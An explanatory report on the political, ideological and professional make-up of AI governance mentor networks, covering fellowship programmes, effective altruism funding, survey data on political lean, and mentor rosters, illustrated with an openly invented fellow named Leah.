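# The political and ideological make-up of mentor networks in AI governance

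## How newcomers to AI governance find mentors, and what "political make-up" means

AI governance is research and practical work on the laws, policies and institutions that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Newcomers learn much of what they know about the field, and meet most of their contacts in it, through mentors, who are researchers, officials and policy staff who supervise them, advise them and recommend them for jobs. A small number of fellowships and research programmes bring mentors and newcomers together, and philanthropic funders pay for many of these programmes. Mentors, programmes and funders make up a mentor network. The networks in AI governance have a reputation for leaning towards universities, the political centre-left and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund ways to do the most good. This reputation matters in Washington because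 an official who thinks an adviser is a partisan of the other side may stop listening.

### The work and the ways into it

Part of the work is research. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a research fellowship in Berkeley and London with a governance track, where fellows study topics such as data centre inspections and how Congress can keep overseeing an executive branch that uses AI. According to MATS's *Policy and Governance*, each project should end in a concrete product, such as a policy memo, a comment on a draft regulation or a technical specification. Other people work in government, as congressional staff who draft bills or Commerce Department officials who write export controls (limits on selling certain goods abroad, here mainly advanced AI chips to China). 80,000 Hours' career guide *The US AI policy landscape* also includes work on liability rules for companies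 whose systems cause serious harm, and on safety tests before a powerful system goes into use.

Newcomers usually enter by one of three routes. One is a mentored research programme, which gives them a stipend, a supervisor and about three months to finish a project. MATS takes about 120 fellows at a time, most of them outside its governance track. The ERA fellowship in Cambridge, England, planned to take 30 to 35 fellows in winter 2027 across one technical stream and two governance streams, according to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank with offices in Washington and London, expected to take up to 45, all for policy work, according to its announcement, *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*.

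A placement fellowship trains people and then pays them to work for a time in a government office or think tank. The Horizon Fellowship does this for up to two years, at a base salary of $130,000 for its middle grade, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon pays the fellows, but the congressional office, agency or think tank that hosts them directs their work. TechCongress, an older programme, has put 140 technologists into congressional offices for a year each. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* reports that TechCongress's 2026 class has sixteen fellows and that their hosts include Democratic and Republican offices.

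The third route suits people with established careers who cannot, or need not, start again. Horizon's Career Accelerator runs online from September to May and is open to, among others, experienced policy professionals who have recently become interested in AI, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) runs a fellowship for professionals with little policy experience, offering training sessions, reading groups and a retreat with mentors. Participants in these programmes probably have less contact with any single mentor than they would in a three-month research programme.

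### One newcomer, from application to first job

Leah is invented, but the programme rules she encounters are real. She has spent four years at a state electricity regulator and wants to work on the power that data centres use. A former professor tells her about the IAPS fellowship, and without that conversation she would not have applied. Such tips are common. According to Georgetown University's *Alumni Profiles*, a graduate of one of its master's programmes applied to Horizon because an adjunct professor recommended it. *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027*, a post by ERA's organisers on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks readers to encourage suitable people in person, because a recommendation makes people more likely to apply even when they have already heard of the programme.

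After Leah passes a written task and two interviews, IAPS looks for a supervisor for her. Mentors at IAPS have the final say on whether to work with a given fellow, so this is the first time a mentor has made a decision about her since her professor spoke up. Mentors have even more influence at MATS, where people apply to "streams", each made up of one or a few mentors with a research theme. Each stream ranks its own applicants. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, an unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 intake, reports about 2,200 applicants, 1,059 who reached the stage where streams do the ranking, and about 120 offers. Staff and automated screening therefore removed about half of the applicants, and the mentors' rankings then cut the rest by almost nine-tenths. Applicants' preferences also counted, and 66 of the 108 who accepted went to one of their first three choices. At ERA, staff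 choose the fellows and a research manager then finds each one a mentor, so mentors have little say over who enters.

Leah then needs a research question. IAPS usually puts fellows into their supervisor's existing line of work and lets only a limited number bring their own project. Leah's supervisor studies chip exports, so her electricity project becomes a paper on how officials could check where exported chips end up, and for the next few years people will know her as someone who works on chips. At another program, she might have kept her topic. At MATS, the approach varies by stream. One mentor may assign a project, another may offer a list, and a third may expect fellows to bring their own idea for the mentor to approve. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, gives fellows the most freedom of the three. They choose their own topic with a supervisor's input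 after two weeks of exploring options, according to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*.

In their weekly meetings, Leah's supervisor also tells her what to read. ERA lists this among a mentor's ordinary duties in a weekly one-hour call, along with advice on where and when to publish. Because Leah knows little of the literature, the first twenty papers she reads will largely determine whether she frames the problem as a possible catastrophe, as competition with China, or as harm to families. Nobody seems to have measured how long such early framings last.

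80,000 Hours calls policy "highly network-driven", and *Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy* makes the same point about Washington, where many people find jobs through personal contacts rather than advertisements. A mentor can introduce a newcomer only to people the mentor knows. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, its mentors have come from the University of Cambridge, the UK AI Security Institute, GovAI, the RAND Corporation and AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A newcomer who wanted to meet Republican committee staff, pastors or union officials would have to hope for a mentor with unusual contacts.

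In August Leah applies to Horizon, which checks references. Her supervisor is the only person who has seen her do policy work, so the supervisor's opinion matters a lot. MATS also contacts referees and, according to its *Winter 2026*, sends them its own questions, which makes it harder for a referee to write a polite letter that says little. Leah gets in, trains part-time from January to March, and spends April and May looking for a host. Horizon helps with introductions and interview practice, and she decides which offices to pursue.

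The following summer she starts in a Senate office, where a legislative director becomes her second mentor and directs all her work. In practice, she has now also joined the office's party. 80,000 Hours warns that people who work in Congress almost always pick one party and stay with it. Fellows can also end up in offices they hadn't planned on. Victoria Houed, a TechCongress fellow, told Roll Call that she had hoped to work on consumer protection and landed in the office of the Speaker of the House.

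Most people who enter the field through these programmes stay in it. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni went on to full-time roles in policy and government, and TechCongress's founder reports that two-thirds of its graduates moved into public service or non-profit work. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. These are the programmes' own figures, and nobody has compared the alumni with similar applicants the programmes rejected, some of whom would have found such jobs anyway. The figures do show that people trained by a few mentors make up a lasting part of the field's workforce.

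### Effective altruism and Coefficient Giving

Effective altruism (EA) began with the question of which charities do the most good per dollar, and its adherents still give heavily to global health and animal welfare. Reducing risk from advanced AI has become one of its leading causes. Many in the movement think AI could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and thought few others were working on it.

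Much of the money behind the movement's ideas in AI governance came through Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main backers are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. In its press release on the name change, Coefficient Giving (2025) put its giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion. In 2025 alone it directed over $1 billion, including somewhat more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures (*2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). When the name changed, its staff wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that their relationship with the movement was unchanged and that they would go on funding groups such as the Centre for Effective Altruism (*Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today*).

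The letter also helps explain why funders and mentors so often know each other. When Coefficient began funding work on AI risk in 2015, the field was so small that the money went mainly to talent pipelines and young research centres. One early grant, $250,000 in 2019, went to a student side project that grew into MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows. People who came through such programmes took jobs in the field, and some now supervise the next intake. The programmes also share people. Onni Aarne was an ERA mentor in 2023 and an IAPS mentor in 2026, and Peter Wildeford, who co-founded IAPS, has a mentor profile at MATS.

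Mentorship programs recruit partly through effective altruism (EA) channels. MATS advises applicants to use the 80,000 Hours career guide and the EA Opportunities Board, and lists Coefficient Giving as a possible funder of beginners' research. The board has advertised MATS in *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, Horizon in *2026 Horizon Fellowship* and ERA in *Fellowship (Winter 2026)*. The ERA listing is tagged "Direct/increased engagement with EA", but the MATS listing is not.

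All this is good evidence of a shared circle but weak evidence of what anyone in it believes. Posting a notice on a job board takes almost no effort. A researcher can take a grant from Coefficient Giving, or a salary from a think tank that relies on such grants, without having any interest in the movement.

### Four measures that people run together

People usually mix four things when they talk about a network's "politics". Party affiliation is the most straightforward, and means being registered with a party, running as its candidate, or serving as its appointee or aide. Ideology means a person's views on issues such as taxes, regulation, defence and the family, and it often doesn't match their party. A movement tie is a connection to an organised cause, here mostly effective altruism (EA), and ranges from calling oneself an effective altruist to having once taken a grant. Professional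 background is where someone made a career, such as a university, the armed forces, a company or a legislature. A network's composition is the mix of its members on all four.

Two invented mentors show how far the measures can come apart.

| | Carol | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Registered Republican | Registered Democrat |
| Ideology | Conservative on taxes and family policy; wants strict federal rules for AI | Wants high defence spending and light regulation of business |
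| Movement tie | Ten years at a think tank that lives on EA grants | None |
| Professional background | Policy research | Navy, then the Pentagon's civil service |

Critics who count mentors with ties to EA would count only Carol, while those who count Democrats would count only Daniel. Carol is probably the better mentor if Leah needs a Republican senator's office to return her call, and she is also more likely than Daniel to give Leah a reading list about catastrophic risk. A network can therefore recruit more Republicans without weakening its ties to EA, or recruit outside EA without adding any Republicans.

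The four measures also differ in how easily an outsider can observe them. Professional background is easy to find because programmes publish biographies. The 2023 and 2024 lists in ERA's *2024 Mentors* include law professors, doctoral students, a retired vice admiral who had commanded the US Seventh Fleet, a RAND fellow who had once worked for Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and a graduate student who had worked as an "EA grantee". The last two biographies mention a past job and a past grant, but no biography on the lists gives a mentor's present party or convictions. Party is visible mainly where the job requires it, as with congressional aides and political appointees. Career civil servants serve under both parties, and think tanks may or may not have an allegiance. Unless a mentor has published a statement of their ideology, an outsider can learn it only by asking.

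The common claim that AI governance mentors lean towards EA, the academy and the centre-left is therefore three claims, one about movement ties, one about careers, and one about party and ideology together. Any of them could be true while the others are false. A survey that asked mentors about their movement ties, careers, party and ideology would largely settle the matter, but a search found no such survey. The closest substitutes are surveys of the wider communities that mentors come from and the rosters that programmes publish.

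## What surveys show about politics in the pool that supplies mentors

AI governance programmes draw many of their mentors from effective altruism and AI safety research. Surveys of both communities show that they lean clearly to the left, with very few people calling themselves conservative or right-leaning. But the surveys cover a movement and a technical research field spread over several countries, and most respondents will never supervise anyone in Washington. Mentors could be further left or right than this pool. A programme that recruits former officials may have a higher share of Republicans, and some mentors, such as retired officers and law professors, may never have belonged to either community.

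### The EA Surveys of 2022 and 2024

Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises funders and charities, runs a recurring survey of effective altruists called the EA Survey. Of the 2,078 people who took part in 2024, 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left and 4.5% on the right or centre-right, a ratio of more than 15 to one. Another 11.9% placed themselves in the centre, and 7.3% chose "libertarian".

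The survey is voluntary, and nobody has a list of all effective altruists to check the sample against. The survey team suspects that less involved people are the most likely to skip it. Any such gap probably matters less for mentors than for the movement as a whole, because mentors tend to be heavily involved in their field. Highly engaged respondents were also more likely than others to be pursuing careers in government and policy (12.8% versus 7.2%).

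The previous round was larger and further to the left. Sleegers and Moss, in *EA Survey 2022*, report 3,567 respondents, of whom 76.6% leaned left and 2.9% leaned right. Among respondents in the United States the figures were 77% and 2.1%, or about 37 to 1. The American figures are more useful for Washington, although they rest on very few right-leaning respondents.

The right-leaning share rose from 2.9% to 4.5% mostly because the sample shrank. Each round seems to have had roughly 80 to 90 right-leaning respondents, while the total number of respondents fell by two-fifths. The right-leaning counts are estimates because some people skipped the politics question.

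Between the 2022 and 2024 rounds, the share who called themselves "left" fell, while the centre-left and centre shares grew. Readers of the 2024 results disagreed about why. One argued that many people on the left had probably quit the movement after its recent scandals, since a mass change of political views seemed unlikely. Another pointed out that the left's share had been unusually high in 2022, so part of the fall could be noise.

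The survey team looked at the people it could identify in both rounds. Of the 228 who chose "left" in 2022 and reported their politics again in 2024, 154 chose it again and 61 had moved to the centre-left. Those 61 make up 27% of the group, close to the overall fall of 28.8% in the left's share. People on the left were only slightly more likely to be missing from the second round (77%) than people on the centre-left (73%) or in the centre (74%). Someone missing from the second round may have left the movement, ignored the survey or typed a different email address, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that most of the drift came from people who stayed and changed how they describe themselves.

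### AE Studio's survey of effective altruists and alignment researchers

AE Studio is a company that researches alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In November 2024, its *Making a conservative case for alignment* reported that over 98% of effective altruists and alignment researchers did not identify as conservative. AE Studio was by then pitching AI safety to Republican lawmakers, and it cited the figure as a reason for others to think about how to do the same.

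The figure of "over 98% not conservative" comes from two surveys earlier that year. According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers answered, and two of the effective altruists and four of the researchers called themselves conservative. The write-up summarises the answers without quoting the question. Not all of the other respondents were on the left. About 80% of the effective altruists described themselves as progressive to some extent, but only about 55% of the alignment researchers did, according to Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. The rest of the researchers held a mixture of other views, including many written-in answers that AE Studio grouped under "Other".

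AE Studio found nearly all of its respondents by posting an open form on the EA Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. It offered to give $40 to charity for each eligible person. Effective altruists were eligible if they spent more than five hours a week on one of the movement's causes, and researchers were eligible if they held a current grant for alignment work. Others could answer too, and in the comments on its *Survey for alignment researchers!*, AE Studio encouraged anyone associated with alignment to take part. The donation list adds up to 257 people, so nearly a third of respondents either were ineligible or answered after the donations stopped on 9 March.

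Some readers doubted the sample. One had given up on the form because of its length and expected those who finished it to be junior and less involved. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Its write-up had already reported that 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. Another reader had heard about the survey in the Slack workspace of AI Safety Camp, a training programme short of money, and had filled it in mainly to earn the camp the $40 donation. AE Studio answered that only 7 of 124 respondents said they were involved with the camp. But 37 of the 93 researchers who earned a donation sent it to the camp, so the sample may have included more supporters of the camp than participants in it.

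The two sources also give different figures for effective altruists. If 4.5% of them lean right, a random sample of 250 should include about eleven such people, but AE Studio found two conservatives. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about once in a thousand samples. Some people on the centre-right may not consider themselves "conservative", which could explain part of the gap. Differences in who answered may explain another part. AE Studio aimed its EA survey at people outside technical alignment work, and they rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk. In the much larger EA Survey, the most engaged people gave AI risk one of the highest priorities. AE Studio's effective altruists are therefore probably unrepresentative of those who become AI governance mentors, and the EA Survey is the better guide to that group. Only AE Studio gives a figure for alignment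 researchers, which is four conservatives out of 125.

### What the skew means for a newcomer's contacts

If 4.5% of possible contacts lean right and Leah, the invented fellow from the previous section, meets people at random, the chance that none of her first five contacts leans right is 0.955⁵, or about 79%. For ten contacts, it is about 63%. She would need sixteen contacts before it became more likely than not that at least one leaned right.

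For comparison, YouGov's *Political Viewpoint* reports a poll of 3,288 adult US citizens in November and December 2024, in which 11% placed themselves on the centre-right, 16% on the right and 7% on the far right. With 34% right of centre, the chance that five people picked at random include nobody from that group falls to about 13%.

| Group from which contacts come | Right of centre | None among five | None among ten |
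|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists, 2024 | 4.5% | 79% | 63% |
| The same, with libertarians counted as right | 11.8% | 53% | 28% |
| Effective altruists in the US, 2022 | 2.1% | 90% | 81% |
| US adults, late 2024 | 34% | 13% | 2% |
| US adults under 30, late 2024 | 21% | 31% | 9% |

The second row is there because the two scales differ. Effective altruists could choose "libertarian", but YouGov didn't offer that option, so American libertarians had to pick a point between far left and far right or answer "not sure", as 15% of the sample did. Counting every libertarian as right-wing overstates the right-wing share, so the comparable figure for effective altruists probably lies between 4.5% and 11.8%. "Left" also means different things in different countries. A Dutch reader of the 2022 results found it odd to hear American Democrats called left-wing. YouGov also weighted its sample to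 match the adult population, and nobody can weight a sample of effective altruists to match all effective altruists.

Fellows also don't meet people at random. Leah meets the people her mentor knows, and people's acquaintances tend to resemble them. In the extreme case, every mentor's circle is either entirely right-leaning or has nobody on the right, and all of Leah's contacts come from one circle. Her chance of meeting nobody on the right is then 95.5%, however many people she meets. A few fellows would know many conservatives and the rest would know none. Real circles are more mixed, but any clustering raises the figure above 79%. Being in Washington lowers it, because a fellow there can approach Republicans directly, and a programme can invite Republican speakers. The calculation is best read as a rough guide to what happens when nobody makes an effort to meet people on the right.

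The survey also measures ideology rather than party, which may matter more to a newcomer. In the YouGov poll, only about 70% of Republicans placed themselves right of centre, and most of the others chose the centre or were not sure. A mentor who ticks "centre" could be a registered Republican with good contacts in the party.

### Why the skew exists

Commenters argued at length about the causes of the 2022 results. One, who leaned centre-right and libertarian, wrote that if the gap concerned race, sex or class, many people would take it as prima facie evidence of discrimination and want it fixed urgently. The movement did make an effort to recruit women and people who are not white. But the commenter said that many effective altruists resisted drawing the same conclusion about conservatives, or even the milder one that the movement recruits too few of them and fails to keep those it gets.

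Some people replied that the left-leaning skew comes from self-selection, because people on the left care more about strangers abroad, are less religious and so keener on secular charities, and are more comfortable judging actions by their consequences. The same reader thought this was partly true, but could imagine socially conservative libertarians, fed up with ineffective government policies, having built most of the movement and given it the opposite skew. Another reader argued that concern for distant strangers can't explain much about who worries about AI catastrophe, since a catastrophe would kill their own families too, and that religious conservatives may well be more suspicious of big technology companies than the average person. If that is right, self-selection explains less of the skew in AI governance than in global health.

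Others doubted that the label "left" means much. One reader argued that educated city professionals use it partly to show which group they belong to, and that the movement's real ideology is a technocratic liberalism that many old-fashioned moderate Republicans would share. This may be true of some respondents, but it would not help a newcomer who needs contacts whom conservatives trust.

Youth, education and exposure account for part of the gap. The median respondent in 2024 was 31, and young people lean left, but only modestly. YouGov found that 28% of Americans under 30 placed themselves left of centre and 21% right of centre, a ratio of 4 to 3. Sleegers and Moss, replying to readers, gave figures with the same ratio for Americans with postgraduate degrees, of whom 36% were liberal and 27% conservative. An earlier survey of the public suggested that about twice as many Democrats as Republicans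 had heard of effective altruism. Youth and exposure together would give a ratio of a little under 3 to 1, and education would raise it somewhat further. The ratio among American effective altruists in 2022 was about 37 to 1, so most of the gap remains.

Recruitment at elite universities could explain some of the shortage of conservatives, because the movement has long run student groups at places such as Oxford and Harvard, where students may be further left than graduates in general. Sleegers and Moss thought this could not explain much, since only 18.4% of the 2022 respondents had attended a top-25 university and 61.3% had attended one outside the top 250. The 2024 figures weaken that argument. Of the respondents who named a university that year, almost 30% had attended one in the top 25 and almost 80% one in the top 200. The difference is so large that the two rounds must have used different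 counting methods. Even so, elite recruitment can't explain the whole shortage. If the 70% from outside the top 25 were as conservative as Americans with postgraduate degrees, about 19% of the movement would be conservative even if nobody from the top 25 was.

The remaining possible explanation for the skew is the climate inside the movement. Members have described speakers who assume that everyone in the room votes Democratic, and jokes about Trump voters and creationists. One reader of the 2022 results pointed out that a skew can also persist without any hostility, because people who see few others like themselves conclude that a place is not for them. The follow-up of individual respondents offers a little evidence about the climate. Of 79 people on the right or centre-right in 2022, 67 were missing two years later, compared with about 59 if they had gone missing at the same rate as people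 on the left and centre-left. The difference of eight people is too small to support much of a conclusion, but it is in the direction we would expect if the climate were unwelcoming.

Better evidence could be gathered, because the explanations make different predictions. If conservatives simply don't share the movement's values, they should show little interest however its ideas are described. Moss suggested testing this by presenting the ideas in different terms to people on the left and right and comparing their interest. He also proposed showing people an account of a conference where everybody is liberal, or one where some attendees are conservative, and asking whether they would like to get involved. If the second account attracted many more conservatives, the movement's political climate would matter a good deal. If the main obstacle were that few conservatives have heard of the movement,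 those who have should join about as readily as liberals who have. If elite universities were the cause, right-leaning members should be much more common among graduates of other universities, which Rethink Priorities could check with the data it already has.

The most direct test for mentor programmes would be to track applicants by their politics from application to offer to first job. A programme that gets few conservative applicants has a problem with outreach or with the appeal of its subject. One that gets many but accepts few should examine how it selects fellows. A programme whose conservative fellows leave the field early should ask them why. The discrimination argument is most useful as a reason to collect these figures. A lopsided total doesn't prove political discrimination any more than it proves discrimination by sex or race, but a gap of 37 to 1 that age, education and exposure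 only partly explain deserves the same scrutiny in all three cases.

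## What mentor rosters show, and how a mentor shapes a newcomer's work

The programmes' own rosters are a better guide than the surveys to mentors' professional backgrounds and, less reliably, to their movement ties.

### Where the mentors work

ERA's rosters for 2023 and 2024 have 28 entries. MATS gives each stream its own page, usually titled with the mentor's name. The table includes thirteen policy and governance mentors from its recent intakes. Each mentor counts once per roster, under the first current job in the biography or, if there is none, the job in the profile's heading. Doctoral students count as academics.

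| Current job | ERA 2023 | ERA 2024 | MATS, recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| University or academic institute | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Think tank or policy research group | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| AI safety non-profit | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Philanthropic funder | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Government | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AI company | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Congressional office | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 16 | 13 |

Three of the seven MATS mentors at think tanks work at RAND and two at IAPS. The others are Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). The three mentors at a non-profit work for the Safe AI Forum and share a stream on cooperation between states, which MATS's *Fynn Heide, Saad Siddiqui, Isabella Duan* describes. Both mentors at a funder work for Longview Philanthropy. The government mentor is a science adviser who works with officials across California's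 state government, according to MATS's *Michael Chen*.

At ERA, 18 of the 28 entries are academics, which fits the common claim that mentors come from universities. But about twelve of the 28 do mainly technical research and would be unlikely to supervise a policy paper. Without them, academics make up nine of sixteen. The MATS column has no academics partly because it is incomplete. It omits, for instance, a stream on technical governance that follows "an academic collaboration model", according to MATS's *TAIGR*, and another in which fellows work alongside doctoral students. The count also depends on which affiliation is used for each mentor. Aidan O'Gara's profile heading gives Oxford University, where he is a part-time doctoral student, but his biography in MATS's *Aidan O'Gara* begins with his job as a grantmaker at Longview.

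None of these mentors has a main job at an AI company, although ERA has since named OpenAI and Anthropic among its mentors' employers. Ten of the 41 entries describe work for a government or service in the armed forces. Of the four at MATS, only one worked for the US federal government, and the others worked for Canada, Australia and California. None of the 28 ERA entries, and none of the ten MATS biographies that give a full career history, lists a job in a congressional office. A newcomer who wants to learn how a committee drafts a bill may therefore have to learn from someone who has only watched from outside Congress.

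Some newcomers have more government experience than their mentors. Twelve of the 28 fellows listed in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* had worked for a government, a legislature or the armed forces, including one for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and another in the US Senate. MATS also encourages applications from policy professionals with backgrounds in fields such as national security and US-China relations. Fellows with more government experience than their mentors probably do some of the teaching.

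### Counting ties to effective altruism

The number of mentors with a movement tie depends almost entirely on how a tie is defined. A strict rule would count only mentors whose biographies mention effective altruism or Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. Four of the 28 ERA entries meet it, and none of the ten full MATS biographies do. A loose rule would count anyone who has worked at a non-profit focused on AI safety or another catastrophic risk. Ten of the thirteen MATS mentors meet that rule, all but Hammond, Egan and Mauricio Baker of RAND. The loose rule measures experience in the AI safety field, which overlaps with effective altruism but includes many people who have never been involved in it.

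Matthew Gentzel appears on both programmes' rosters, with a different biography on each. The one on ERA's 2023 roster, which mentions a degree course he would start in autumn 2018, describes him as a former "EA grantee" and the founder of Effective Altruism Policy Analytics. MATS's *Matthew Gentzel* lists work for the Defense Department, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and OpenAI, and omits both earlier items. A researcher using the older biography would count him as having ties to the effective altruism movement, but would probably classify him under national security if using the newer one. Both biographies can be accurate, since people choose what to include for a given audience and drop old jobs as they get new ones, but we can't tell from either what he believes today.

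The rosters don't contain enough information to test the claim that mentors lean to the centre-left. Of the thirteen MATS mentors, only Hammond has a stream page that mentions a political side, and that is because one of the projects on offer concerns "center-right" talent. None of the other profiles gives the mentor or the mentor's employer a political label.

The rosters add to the examples of people who move between programmes. Dave Banerjee managed research at ERA before he became a mentor at MATS, and McKenna Fitzgerald was on MATS's staff before she mentored there. Among the IAPS fellows, two had been through MATS and one through GovAI. Funders' employees also mentor. In a group of ten MATS mentors, most of them in biosecurity, three worked at Coefficient Giving. Fellows in Gentzel's governance stream may help with grantmaking instead of writing a paper. A newcomer in one of these streams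 works for someone whose organisation may later decide on her funding. That gives her a good reason to stay on friendly terms, and perhaps a reason not to argue too much.

### Three streams side by side

Hammond, Fitzgerald and Banerjee each lead a MATS stream on American policy. Hammond directs AI policy at FAI, which also runs a fellowship for conservatives in Washington. He has been an economist for the Canadian government and director of social policy at the Niskanen Center, a think tank. Fitzgerald is at RAND and previously led political engagement on AI safety in the San Francisco Bay Area for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Banerjee, a former security engineer, works at IAPS on the risk that AI lets a few people gain extreme power. This comparison draws on MATS's *FAI AI Team*, *McKenna Fitzgerald* and *Dave Banerjee*.

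| | Hammond (FAI) | Fitzgerald (RAND) | Banerjee (IAPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Practical policy questions of the day, and others that may arise as AI advances | Congress may have no vetted ideas ready when an AI incident makes action possible | Government may adopt AI faster than Congress can oversee it |
| Characteristic terms | "positive diffusion", "reindustrialization", "industrial explosion" | "policy windows", "warning shot", "Overton window" | "checks and balances", "whistleblowing", "compute parity" |
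| Intended audience | Congress and the executive branch | Mainly Congress | People who oversee agencies, and the public |
| Typical product | A model law or a design for an institution | A set of responses matched to possible crises | A public report proposing reforms |
| What applicants need | Good writing and basic knowledge of policy and economics | Knowledge of how Congress works and of current AI bills | Clear reasoning, writing ability and good organisation |

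The three mentors focus on different problems. Several of Hammond's projects are based on the view that the country needs to adopt AI well. One is a model law for a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies try out products under relaxed rules, and another deals with supply chains in an "industrial explosion", a period of very rapid growth in manufacturing capacity. Fitzgerald expects politicians to become open to different policies within weeks of a crisis, and wants those policies drafted beforehand. Her earlier fellows prepared for AI-enabled biological attacks and for mass unemployment. Banerjee is mainly concerned with the government's own use of AI. He expects human overseers to fall behind as agencies use it to make more decisions more quickly.

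The mentors agree more than these descriptions suggest. Hammond and Banerjee both offer work on the concentration of power, though Hammond's project would limit it through new forms of corporate governance, while Banerjee is mainly concerned with the executive branch. Both are also interested in auditors. Hammond's fellows could design a system of independent bodies that audit AI companies, and Banerjee's could design AI auditors that check government records without exposing secrets. Much of the reading for one project would also be useful for the other. Fitzgerald's description does not mention concentration of power, but she is open to other directions, and a sudden seizure of power would fit her method of preparing for crises.

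These similarities make it hard to guess a mentor's politics from a project list. Only one of Hammond's seven suggested projects, finding and placing conservative and centre-right talent, is openly political. Oversight of the executive branch tends to appeal most to whichever party doesn't hold the presidency, so Banerjee's report could appeal more to Democrats in one year and to Republicans in another. The project descriptions show how each mentor approaches a policy problem, which may affect a newcomer more than how the mentor votes.

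Suppose Leah, the invented fellow who came from an electricity regulator, had brought her data-centre project to each of them. With Hammond, she might have studied the power grid as an obstacle to building new factories. With Fitzgerald, she might have drafted a bill for Congress to take up after a major blackout. With Banerjee, she might have asked how Congress could check an agency that uses AI to decide who gets power in a shortage. She would have used the same knowledge of electricity each time but ended up with different readers and a different reputation.

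### How a mentor influences the work

A mentor's list of research questions is the best-documented influence on a newcomer's work, because mentors publish their lists and describe how they choose projects. According to MATS's *Mauricio Baker*, Baker's fellows can work on verifying AI treaties, how to fund safety research or tracking job losses, or suggest another topic. In one MATS governance stream, fellows bring their own ideas, but mentors may change a project's scope if it strays too far. A question can also contain an assumption. One mentor in an earlier MATS intake suspects that a disaster would force the government to act as insurer of last resort, and wants fellows to design that insurance well. A fellow who doubts that such a disaster is likely, or thinks the government should refuse, would have to argue against the purpose of the stream.

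Applicants also influence these choices, because they choose their streams and many pick a subject they already like. A fellow who writes about treaties under Baker may have wanted to write about treaties before she had heard of him. To separate a mentor's influence from an applicant's existing interests, MATS would need to compare what people proposed in their applications with what they wrote and what they worked on a few years later. It could also use its matching records to compare applicants who just made a stream's list with those who just missed it and went elsewhere. If the two groups had similar interests at the start but different careers afterwards, the mentor probably caused some of the difference.

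What fellows read is harder to trace, because few streams publish a reading list. Some of the reading happens before a fellow arrives. A MATS stream on China and the West asked applicants for a good understanding of Chinese AI governance and of the main areas of risk, which it listed as cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anyone preparing an application would learn to group loss of control with dangers that have a much longer history.

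Mentors use different vocabulary in their stream descriptions. Egan's topics include whether Chinese developers use American chips through the cloud, and what this means for "US national security and AI dominance", according to MATS's *Janet Egan*. Gentzel's include blind spots in "X-risk mitigation" (X-risk is short for existential risk). A fellow who learns to write for Egan will probably find it easier to talk to defence staff, while "X-risk" is familiar in AI safety but may need explaining elsewhere. But people can learn to change their wording for different audiences, and Egan's biography describes this as part of her work. Researchers could test for a lasting effect by comparing fellows' writing from before the programme, at its end and two years later.

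Mentors also review drafts. Baker offers detailed comments on research plans and drafts, and Egan offers written feedback. A reviewer's experience affects which mistakes she catches. Someone who has worked in a ministry may notice that a proposal gives an agency a job it has no legal power to do, and an economist may notice that nobody has worked out the cost. If none of the reviewers has worked in a Republican office, a fellow may learn only after publication which passages put Republican staff off. These effects are plausible, but the programmes don't publish drafts with the comments, so outsiders can't tell how often a mentor changes a conclusion rather than just a paragraph.

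Fellows also get advice from research managers, who meet most of them every week and help with research strategy, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Fellows usually spend at least an hour a week with their mentor, and the three streams in the comparison offer one to two hours. In a forty-hour week, that is 2.5% to 5% of a fellow's working time. Long conversations with a mentor therefore probably affect a fellow's work less than an early decision about the research question, which determines what she does with the rest of her time.

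Mentors and programs publish offers of introductions, but there is no record of how many introductions took place or what came of them. Banerjee offers to help fellows reach people who oversee the government, such as congressional committee staff, inspectors general (who investigate agencies from inside) and the Government Accountability Office (which audits agencies for Congress). Egan offers introductions to others in the field. GovAI advertises a network of experts and "bipartisan engagement" in its Washington fellowship. That promise would be more informative with a count of the Republican and Democratic offices that fellows had met.

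Fellows also meet people through each other. MATS fellows share offices and housing, and earlier groups went together to meetups for readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with people interested in AI safety and effective altruism. A programme could hire mentors from across the political spectrum and still leave its fellows with a narrow circle of friends. Those friends may matter more than mentors to someone in her twenties who has just moved to Berkeley.

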